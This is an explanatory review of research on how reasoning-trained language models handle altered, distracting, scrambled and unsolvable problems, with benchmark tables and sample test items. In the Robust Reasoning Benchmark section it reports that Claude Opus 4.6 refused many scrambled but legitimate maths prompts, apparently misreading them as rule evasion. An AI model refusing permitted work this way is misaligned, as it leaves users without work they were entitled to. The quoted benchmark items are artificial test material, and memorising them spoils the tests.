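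o1-preview has less of an excuse in a question about school supplies. The question lists today's prices, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

In March 2026, testers reran the experiment to see how much of the drop in accuracy comes from ambiguity. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same style of prompt as in 2024, though the write-up doesn't give the thinking setting for the Claude models. The original questions with irrelevant clauses were never public, so the testers had Opus 4.6 write new clauses, of which 945 were usable. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024.

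The testers then had GPT-5.5 label each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labeled only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. This was true even of the GPT-4o version that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* came out. Progress between 2024 and 2026 therefore can't explain the difference, and the wording of the clauses probably does.

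The rerun also has weaknesses. It used newly written clauses, which may be easier to dismiss than the originals. With 117 questions, it could miss a real drop of two or three points, though it would be unlikely to miss one of thirty. Opus 4.6, as a second auditor, kept 36% of the clauses, and the drops on that larger set were also indistinguishable from zero. But the two auditors agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

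The audit is also partly circular. A model taking the test has to recognize that a clause doesn't matter, and a language model acting as auditor has to make the same judgment, so it will tend to keep the clauses that language models easily ignore. It also removed some that a careful reader would ignore, such as "though last month they were on sale for €12 each". Last month's price doesn't change today's, and this clause is much like the one that misled o1-preview. Human auditors could separate the unclear clauses from those that are irrelevant but tempting to use.

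A 2024 experiment is some evidence that ambiguity is not the whole explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved examples in which the solution did not use an irrelevant clause. These examples should have made the intended reading clear, but Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. However, both are small models without long reasoning and may have been poor at learning from examples.

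GPT-4o's fall to 63.1% is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't reason about school mathematics, because much of the fall may reflect a sensible guess about what the questioner wanted.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) found much larger swings in performance by changing only the numbers in a single question. The question is "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

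Each combination of model, numbers and prompt had at least 30 trials. GPT-4, which does not reason at length, averaged 48%, but it was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most other models stayed below 40%.

Nezhurina and colleagues kept the problem's first sentence but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. The models did well on all three, and the swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. They could evidently identify Alice as a girl and add one, but they often failed to include her when counting her brother's sisters.

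The researchers tested reasoning-trained models on newer variants of the question instead of the original, which had been public since May 2024. In one variant, Alice has male and female friends, everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else, and the model must work out how many female friends one of the male friends has. R1 was right 58.8% of the time and o1-mini 52.9%, although R1 scored 79.8% on the much harder AIME 2024.

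Across three such problems, o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70%, while the largest models without long reasoning, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, stayed below 20%. Comparing V3 with R1 is especially useful because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. Reasoning training improved R1's results on these problems a great deal but did not make it reliable.

Even o1-preview gave inconsistent results on one of the harder versions of the problem, in which Alice and Bob each have a circle of colleagues and a woman called Matilda belongs to both. Its accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 80%, although only the number of Alice's female colleagues changed.

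Some of the swing may come from the test settings. At a low temperature, a model almost always produces its most probable words, so 30 trials of one wording can amount to one response repeated 30 times. A small shift in probability could then turn a score near 100% into one near 0%. Nezhurina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, though they report that other settings gave the same general pattern. They also acknowledge that a handful of related questions is a narrow basis for conclusions about reasoning in general.

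### Edits that keep the method and edits that defeat it

Changing a number in a problem usually leaves the solution method intact, so a model can still answer correctly by applying a method it remembers. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also includes edits that make the remembered method fail. Twelve doctoral students took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and wrote two versions of each. The original method still works on the "simple" version but not on the "hard" one. Both versions stay close to the original wording and have new answers.

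One original problem is to find the probability that three people picked at random from ten at a round table were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three seats must still be consecutive, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

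Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without long reasoning, solved this problem in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the failed attempts, it reduced the new condition to "all three sit consecutively" and gave 1/12.

| Model | Long reasoning | Original | Same method | Method defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Yes | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
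| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

When the method still worked after the edit, the scores of the three reasoning-trained models barely fell, while those of the other three models in the table fell by five or six points. When the edit made the method fail, all six models scored at least 12 points lower than on the simple version.

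The hard versions are also harder mathematics, so that second loss isn't clear evidence of memorization. The students often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for trial and error. The study has no fair control, which would be an equally difficult problem with no well-known original.

Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that memorised methods or assumptions had caused eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%). These numbers are too small to show that o1-mini, the reasoning model, was more prone to such errors.

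One original problem requires finding all integers n that satisfy an equation. The edited version changes the equation and requires only the smallest n. o1-mini answered the edited version correctly in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, it correctly found that 10 and 13 both satisfy the new equation, but it gave both as its answer, as the original problem required.

On the hard versions, showing a model the original problem with its solution helped with many problems it had failed, but also led it to fail others it had solved unaided. The net gain was under five points for most models. Nearly all models improved on the simple versions, where they only had to copy the method.

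Huang and colleagues had people recheck every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from the official one. Their answer key is therefore more trustworthy than ReasoningTrap's key for competition problems with added conditions.

### The same problem in scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the text of each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, without changing the mathematics or the answers. Some rewrites are mild, such as putting "not not" in front of adjectives and numbers. Others reverse the letters of each word, interleave two problems letter by letter, or write the text in a grid where every second line runs backwards. For every rewrite except "not not", the prompt includes an explanation of the change and instructions to undo it before solving the problem.

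All eight models in the test were reasoning-trained. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 3% of accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get around its rules.

Open-weight models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B lost 47%. On the 2024 problems, it scored 16% when every second line ran backwards, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99%. When the text ran down one column and up the next, Qwen3 fell to about 1% and Gemini to 65%.

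Scrambling a question's text, like other format changes, leaves the correct answer the same, so remembering the original could only help. The task is hard because the model must recover the text and retain it. Scrambling breaks words that are often single tokens into fragments, which the model must reassemble letter by letter.

Some models may have run out of tokens while decoding problems that they could otherwise have solved. Each response had a limit of 32,000 tokens, and a response that reached the limit counted as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B, a small Nvidia model, wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems. Golikov and colleagues call the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they didn't test any people.

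In a separate experiment, the researchers left the problems' wording unchanged but put several unrelated problems into one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on the last problem when others came before it. The commercial models' accuracy fell less, but the researchers tested them only on prompts with one problem or four.

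Golikov and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's earlier working. They measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. While a model worked on the last problem, between 10% and 16.5% of its attention in the middle and late layers went to the problems it had finished. This doesn't prove that the old working caused the errors, but it fits AhaPro's finding that models were less likely to keep a wrong answer when the researchers deleted the models' earlier reasoning. A model that begins an altered puzzle by writing out the original solution may face the same kind of interference.

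### Medical questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked the altered questions, 68 remained for which this was the right choice. All six models were instructed to reason step by step.

The two reasoning-trained models lost the least accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 63 correct answers to 57 (92.6% to 83.8%), and o3-mini from 65 to 54 (95.6% to 79.4%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B lost between 26 and 38 percentage points. Llama had the largest drop, from 80.9% to 42.6%.

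Bedi and colleagues see this as evidence of pattern matching, but recall of the answer is an unlikely cause. A model that remembered the right treatment and couldn't find it among the options would have good reason to choose "None of the other answers". The cause is more likely a tendency to pick the best option listed, which medical exams encourage. To answer correctly, a model has to reject every specific option, and long reasoning gives it room to check them one by one.

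For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), Kim, Podlasek and colleagues instead wrote 100 new questions in which the routine answer is wrong. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Other questions give a test result just past the usual threshold for treatment, along with a circumstance in which that threshold doesn't apply. About half of all the questions include the option to seek more information, which is sometimes the right choice.

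Reasoning training made little visible difference here. R1 scored 52% and o1 48%, while DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which do not use long reasoning, each scored 50%. All the models' prompts included worked reasoning, however. Five physicians averaged 66%. In one question about a doubtful blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 proposed measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. The same invented cuff appeared in R1's reasoning trace.

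The physicians' score is low for questions that are meant to need only basic training, and most of the physicians missed the same 20 of the 100. Kim and colleagues checked whether those 20 were faulty. R1 was consistently right on 45% of them and consistently wrong on 40%, and the team argues that flawed questions would have produced inconsistent answers. That would hold for vague questions but not for questions with wrong official answers, since a model that solved one correctly would be marked wrong every time. The researchers also inspected the eight questions that both R1 and the physicians missed, and found no systematic flaw.

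The two studies are compatible. Bedi and colleagues measured how much each model's score dropped relative to the original questions. Kim and colleagues had no original questions for comparison, so their scores reflect medical knowledge and judgement about when to act as well as resistance to routine answers.

*MedEinst* (2026) sorted the mistakes of R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B on diagnostic cases by how each model handled the decisive piece of evidence. Sometimes a model never mentioned the evidence in its reasoning, or mentioned it but settled on the most common diagnosis without checking that diagnosis against the evidence. More advanced models such as GPT-5 also invented a biological mechanism to make the contradictory evidence fit the wrong diagnosis.

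## Questions altered so that they have no answer

An edit can also leave a question with no correct answer, in which case the right response is to say so. As with the impossible jug puzzle, a model can fail by treating the question as answerable. Reasoning training may strengthen this tendency, because if every training question has a known answer, "this can't be done" never earns a reward. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* that this kind of training often assumes a valid solution exists.

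### A 17-minute crossing that takes 20

In the bridge-and-torch puzzle, four people must cross a bridge at night with one torch. The bridge holds two people at a time, and a pair walks at the slower person's pace. In the usual version, they take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross, and the task is to get everyone across in 17. The two fastest cross (2 minutes), the fastest brings the torch back (1), the two slowest cross (10), the second fastest brings the torch back (2), and the two fastest cross again (2).

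If the second person takes 3 minutes instead of 2 and the limit stays at 17, the same plan takes 20 minutes (3 + 1 + 10 + 3 + 3). So does having the fastest walker escort the others one at a time (3 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 10).

No plan takes less than 20 minutes. Four people need at least three trips out and two back, and extra trips don't help. If the two slowest cross separately, the trips out take 10, 5 and at least 3 minutes, and the returns take at least 1 minute each, for a total of at least 20. If they cross together, that trip takes 10 minutes and the other two trips out take at least 3 each. One fast walker must bring the torch back to them and the other must be waiting on the far side to return it afterwards, which adds 1 + 3 minutes and again brings the total to at least 20. If a slow walker carries the torch back instead, the total is higher.

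A model that treats the limit as proof that a plan exists can arrive at a total of 17 minutes in several ways. It can copy the old sum, 2 + 1 + 10 + 2 + 2, although nobody now crosses in 2 minutes. It can leave out one return by the 3-minute walker, which lowers the total from 20 to 17. It can also add a rule, such as one that lets someone throw the torch across.

### School-level puzzles in RoR-Bench

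*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) included 32 unsolvable questions in RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test set with 158 pairs of text questions and 57 pairs with images. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles from brain-teaser blogs and children's puzzle sets, choosing ones that leading models could solve. They then changed as few words as possible to make each puzzle require a completely different solution, and changing a number was not enough. Moderators checked every pair for errors and ambiguity.

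In one original problem, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours on a 3 km/h current. It covers 144 km and needs 12 hours to return. In the altered version, the boat *drifts* downstream for 8 hours, so it covers only 24 km and returns in 2 hours. o1 still answered 12 hours. The unsolvable questions include finding the odd ball with an inaccurate balance and working out which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows.

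Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Yan and colleagues' overall score for the altered text questions includes the unsolvable ones, so the table's score for the solvable ones is (158 × overall score − 32 × unsolvable score) / 126.

| Model | Long reasoning | Originals | Altered, solvable | Altered, no solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 86.1% | 34.0% | 13.8% |
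| o3-mini (high) | Yes | 86.0% | 29.7% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 86.5% | 27.6% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 80.0% | 30.8% | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 77.3% | 30.9% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | On | 81.9% | 28.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Off | 73.7% | 24.1% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 80.9% | 30.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | No | 72.9% | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 71.9% | 22.7% | 3.1% |

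On the altered questions that do have answers, R1 scored about 59 points lower than on the originals, and o1 about 52. Repeated attempts didn't help much. Even when one success in five tries counted as a pass, o1 passed only 43% of all the altered text questions and R1 35%.

The unsolvable questions were harder still for every model in the table. R1 recognised that there was no solution in 5 of 160 responses, and it stayed below 10% even when the prompt guaranteed that the wording was correct. The most informative results come from Claude and Gemini, which ran with thinking both on and off. Turning thinking on made no difference to Claude on the solvable questions, but on the unsolvable ones it recognised that there was no solution in 4 of 160 responses, down from 17. Gemini improved on the solvable questions and fell from 17 to 7 on the unsolvable ones. R1, however, did no worse than V3.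 All these counts come from the same 32 questions, so a few items could account for much of the difference.

Yan and colleagues had to instruct GPT-4o, which marked the responses, not to question the official answers, because without that instruction it disputed the altered problems instead of marking. The instruction makes the marking more consistent, but it also means GPT-4o will mark responses against an official answer even when that answer is wrong.

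In another altered question, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive away from each other, and the official answer is that they never meet. An English translation was ambiguous, as GPT-4.5's output noted, because cars travelling "in opposite directions" could be approaching each other. Yan and colleagues then specified that the eastern car drives east and the western car west. o1 still got it wrong, so the ambiguity doesn't explain its failure.

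### Suspicion without refusal

Removing a fact that a question needs can also make it unanswerable. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this case as a question that has exactly one answer following from its premises, but no longer does once a premise is removed. For instance, if James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, we can work out how far he runs in a week, but not if any of those numbers is missing.

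One study removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K questions and one necessary condition from each of 58 competition problems. It also used 50 formulas with undefined variables and 300 mismatched questions, such as a story about Paco's cookies that ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. GPT-4o judged whether a response identified the gap and declined to answer or asked for more information.

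| Model, on GSM8K | Long reasoning | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number missing | Declined when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |

The reasoning-trained models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, while the others wrote about the same amount or less. In an extreme case, R1 wrote thousands of tokens in response to "What is the value of a?" and answered 2. But long reasoning doesn't always prevent a model from declining to answer, since o1 declined slightly more often than any model in the table without reasoning training. How often a model declines also depends on the kind of gap. On the mismatched questions, R1 declined 84.3% of the time and o1 99.0%.

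A paragraph-by-paragraph check by GPT-4o found that R1 expressed doubt about whether the question could be solved in 95.5% of its responses to the incomplete GSM8K questions. R1 declined to answer in only 16.5%, so at least 79% of its responses expressed doubt but gave an answer anyway. The doubt first appeared, on average, in the second paragraph. That is too early to be explained by very long traces being more likely to contain a stray doubt. A rate for complete questions would show how much of this doubt is routine hesitation.

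A model may detect that a question is missing information and still answer it. Gu and colleagues call this the detection-to-abstention gap and tested whether training can close it. They gave two open reasoning models further reinforcement learning on questions with missing information. The share of these questions that Qwen3-30B-Thinking declined to answer rose from 21.1% to 63.6%, and the share for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 rose from 18.6% to 52.7%. After this training, the Qwen model detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so it still answered some questions that it had found to be incomplete.

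The researchers then trained models to first state whether the question could be answered, and to stop if it couldn't. Models lost a point for refusing an answerable question, so they couldn't score well by refusing everything. After this training, models that detected a gap in the question almost always declined to answer. Whether models try to answer unanswerable questions therefore seems to depend heavily on the questions and rewards used in training, and much less on the length of the reasoning itself.

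### Tests of newer models

The broadest 2026 test covers harder mathematics. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, collected new problems from mathematicians and kept 99 that reviewers had rejected because they contradicted themselves, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model had to diagnose the flaw to score. All eleven models had reasoning on, and these are the average scores over three attempts for eight of them:

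| Model | Flawed problems diagnosed |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 2.7% |

Skill at solving sound problems didn't predict these scores. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4% of the hardest sound problems and GLM-5 solved 9.6%, yet GLM-5 diagnosed more of the flawed ones. Giving models more tokens or reasoning effort helped them solve sound problems, but Son and colleagues found no similar pattern for flawed ones. The Qwen score is consistent with *Inverse IFEval*, in which a Qwen3 Thinking model rarely pointed out flawed questions.

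These scores aren't comparable with RoR-Bench's. The problems here weren't altered to resemble famous ones, and some of their flaws may be hard for a specialist to find. The models tested date from 2025 and early 2026, so the scores also don't show how often models from late 2026 would notice such flaws.

A model may also fail to object to an unsolvable problem because the prompt doesn't say that it can. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) used 1,102 mathematics problems made unsolvable by removing or contradicting information. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode but worked step by step as prompted, called only about a quarter of them unsolvable. That share rose sharply when the prompt allowed the model to say that a problem was unsolvable.

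The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a problem was solvable. On the unsolvable problems in English, the classifier's output matched the model's written verdict 51% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 80% under the one that gave permission. So the model's internal activity often contained information that was missing from its answer. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, and it could have relied on signs of an altered problem that the model never used.

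### Impossible river crossings marked as failures

Testers, like the models, can assume that a puzzle has a solution. In one puzzle from *The Illusion of Thinking*, several actors, each with an agent, must cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The Apple researchers used a two-seat boat for two or three pairs and a three-seat boat for more. A program checked the moves and passed a response only if everyone got across.

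Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that a boat with three seats cannot get six or more pairs across the river. No list of moves could have been correct, yet the models' failures on these puzzles counted as evidence that their reasoning had collapsed.

Lawsen cited a proof from *River Crossing Problems* (2018) that a three-seat boat can't take six pairs across in a related puzzle, in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries where any missionaries are present. The result carries over to actors and agents if the agents are treated as missionaries and the actors as cannibals. Wherever there is an agent, every actor present must have their own agent there, so actors can't outnumber agents. Any solution for the actors would therefore also solve the missionaries' puzzle. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirmed the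 same limit for actors and agents directly. *LLM+AL* (2025) draws on a 1998 list of variations on the missionaries puzzle by the computer scientist John McCarthy, which already included the limit of five pairs for a three-seat boat.

Lawsen also wrote that models had scored zero for correctly recognising that the river-crossing puzzles were unsolvable. This may have happened, but the comment includes no response in which a model recognised this. Models rarely recognised unsolvable questions in RoR-Bench, so many probably listed illegal moves in the river-crossing puzzles instead.

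In a later version of their paper, the Apple researchers dropped the crossings with six or more pairs. They explained that these need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but did not call the dropped versions unsolvable. They maintained that their main finding stood, because most models had failed at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning-trained model, using only solvable crossings. Gemini had little trouble with the two-seat boat, including with three pairs, and reliably took 100 pairs across with four seats. The 100-pair crossing is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and this can be repeated until everyone is over. Gemini did worst with four and five pairs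 in a three-seat boat, where no routine that simple exists. The rerun supports part of Apple's case, since some small crossings remained hard, but it also shows that not all reasoning models of the time failed at three pairs.

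## What longer reasoning does to the answer

A model that reasons longer has more chances to notice a changed condition but also more chances to drift back to the original solution, and both happen. In failed ReasoningTrap traces, later paragraphs resembled the original solution more than earlier ones did. In AhaPro, models were right more often at the end of a trace than with their first candidate answer. Turning thinking mode on and off compares only two settings, so several teams have varied the amount of reasoning in between.

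### Cutting the trace short

A reasoning budget is a limit on the number of tokens a model may use to reason before it answers. Testers can state the limit in the prompt, choose one of a provider's effort levels, or cut the trace off when it reaches the limit. Some divide the budget among many separate attempts instead of using it on one long trace. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that accuracy figures are hard to compare across studies unless each study specifies its method.

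Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning when it reached its budget. They inserted a sentence stating that the user had limited time and that the solution had to come now, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model then wrote its answer. They tried this on the altered competition problems and on the originals, with four responses to each question.

| Budget for Qwen3-32B | Altered AIME, p-pass@1 | Altered AIME, pass@1 | Original AIME, p-pass@1 | Original AIME, pass@1 |
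|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 53.7% | 51.5% | 31.1% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 44.1% | 39.7% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 39.8% | 36.0% | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| No added limit | 33.3% | 29.6% | 75.4% | 72.8% |

The shortest budget gave the best results on the altered problems and the worst on the originals. The MATH500 problems showed the same pattern, but less strongly. A 2,000-token budget raised pass@1 from 30.6% to 42.0% on the altered versions and lowered it from 85.5% to 68.0% on the originals.

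A short limit on reasoning is a poor general fix. On the AIME problems, it raises accuracy by about 22 points on altered questions and lowers it by about 44 on original ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than two-thirds of the questions are altered. For MATH500, the threshold is about 61%. Hardly any user sends such a high proportion of altered questions. Users also can't easily apply the limit to altered questions alone, because they would already have to know which questions had been altered.

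In many traces, the model may have reached the right approach at 2,000 tokens and then replaced it with the familiar solution. But the altered problems are also often easier than the originals. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), which tracked how answers change as the budget grows, found that overthinking set in at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. A short budget might therefore suit the altered problems even if the model never recalled the originals. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test equally easy problems with no well-known original.

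The errors in the answer key could also make short traces score higher, since a model that checks its work for longer is more likely to move away from an answer that the key wrongly marks as correct.

### Trivial questions that resemble famous problems

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They started with counting questions whose answer is always two. In one, you have an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel. How many fruits do you have? They used 2,500 questions with one to five irrelevant statements (distractors) like the riddle, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code instead.

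In the traces, models appeared to judge a question's difficulty by its style. To test this, the researchers wrote 812 trivial questions in the style of famous paradoxes, 92 with no distractors and the rest with one, three, five or seven. One imitates the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday slightly more likely than not. In the imitation, a room holds n people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Google DeepMind put a question of this kind on a recruitment page in February 2025 to screen out the use of language models.

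The study tested nine reasoning-trained models: three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers varied reasoning length in two main ways. In the "controlled" setup, they gave Claude and the open-weight models a token budget and told them to use all of it, and set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high effort. In the "natural" setup, they mentioned no budget, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Ranking within each question keeps hard questions, which tend to draw longer responses, from distorting the comparison.

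In both setups, Claude Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate on the imitation paradoxes as their reasoning grew longer. Their responses typically began with a comparison to the birthday problem or another paradox, then applied its complicated solution. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* plots the effect but does not state the size of the drop. Accuracy for Opus 4, R1 and o3 lies roughly between 20% and 70%, far below the near-perfect scores models reached on the fruit questions with little or no reasoning.

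o3 did better on the imitation paradoxes when they contained *more* distractors. The researchers' explanation is that the extra material hid the famous problem, leaving o3 to answer the simple question at the end. Malek and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they retold puzzles in a new setting. But o3's accuracy stayed fairly stable as its natural reasoning grew longer, so the famous wording seems to have misled it at any length.

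Ordinary distractors affected the models differently. On the fruit questions with riddles, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, and with Python snippets it fell to about 80%. o3 stayed near-perfect on the riddle version in the controlled setup, and longer reasoning improved its accuracy on the Python version. With five riddles, R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest natural responses to 30% in its longest, but it did not fall this way in the controlled setup. Gema and colleagues conclude that distractors mislead Claude models and familiar framings mislead OpenAI's. This fits o3, but familiar framings also misled Opus 4, and both misled R1.

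According to an appendix, Qwen3-32B improves with longer reasoning on the imitation paradoxes, but it did much worse with long reasoning on ReasoningTrap. The effect of length therefore depends on the questions, even for a single model.

The decline was also far from universal. Gema and colleagues found that models stayed accurate when they reasoned longer on standard arithmetic sets, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to school problems. They had built the new tasks to expose a decline.

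### Whether length causes the errors

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy usually rises with response length, peaks and then falls, and that wrong answers often come with longer traces than right ones. But a model may write more because it is stuck, in which case cutting it short wouldn't help.

Gema and colleagues found that all nine models were less accurate in their longer responses to Zebra puzzles in the natural setup. When the researchers raised the requested budget, the three Claude models and o3-mini mostly became more accurate, though the gains were uneven for the two Claude 4 models. If length had caused the errors in the natural setup, requesting more reasoning should have made these models less accurate. The longest natural traces contained a lot of second-guessing and hypothesis testing, which could easily be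 signs that a solution was already going badly.

The controlled setup is better evidence of cause because the researchers chose the budget. But a model told to use every token on a question about two fruits has to keep writing even if it has nothing useful to add. The researchers therefore also told models that they needn't use the whole budget. Claude models still got worse on the fruit questions with riddles, so the instruction to use every token can't be the whole explanation.

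A more direct approach is to check whether a trace contained the right answer before it went wrong. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every line and made the model answer at each cut. If the model could already answer correctly and still did so at the end, they called the extra reasoning "verbose". If it could answer correctly at some point but finished with a wrong answer, they called the reasoning "harmful". Their main tests used ordinary benchmarks and small models that reason about images.

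On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the model R1-VL scored 26.2% when it had to answer immediately and 52.8% after its usual reasoning. It would have scored 68.5% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer. Reasoning therefore doubled its score, even though in about 16% of its responses it reached a correct answer but ended with a wrong one.

That 16% is an upper limit on how often the model really lost a solution, because picking the stopping point requires knowing the correct answer, and a model that guesses differently at each cut will sometimes be right by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful reasoning was more common on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses should be easier. This is a good argument against luck as the main cause, though the open questions may also have been harder.

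They also found that ordinary early stopping removed up to half of the verbose reasoning without reducing the harmful kind. A fixed stopping rule works the same way whether a model has just found the answer or is about to find it. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that models lengthen their reasoning mainly by revising it, and sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Easy prompts and very long responses

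Bamgbose and colleagues measured wasted reasoning in DNR Bench by dividing a model's token count by GPT-4o's for the same prompt. Without special instructions, the reasoning models used up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. In an informal check, coworkers of the researchers averaged 82% accuracy on 25 of the 150 prompts, usually answering in 20 words or fewer.

The scores below count only what each model managed within 1,000 tokens.

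| Type of prompt | Prompts | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to something that doesn't exist | 25 | 72% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Long technical story, then a casual question | 25 | 84% | 80% | 4% | 8% |
| Arithmetic with a contradiction | 25 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convoluted or repetitive question | 25 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
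| Lacks the information needed | 50 | 42% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o did best in all but one category, but the token limit accounts for much of its lead over R1 and o3-mini. When Bamgbose and colleagues removed the limit and told the models how to handle such prompts, both reasoning models overtook GPT-4o on average. The reasoning models could recognise what was wrong with the questions, but without instructions they tended to keep trying to solve them.

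One prompt divides 200 ml of milk among batter, frosting and glaze. The batter takes 60%, and the frosting and glaze share the rest equally, but the frosting uses 70 ml. These amounts are contradictory because only 80 ml remains after the batter, which makes an equal share 40 ml. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 identified the problem almost immediately, then generated more than 29,000 tokens of attempts to reconcile the numbers. When given a warning about such traps, it answered correctly within 2,760 tokens.

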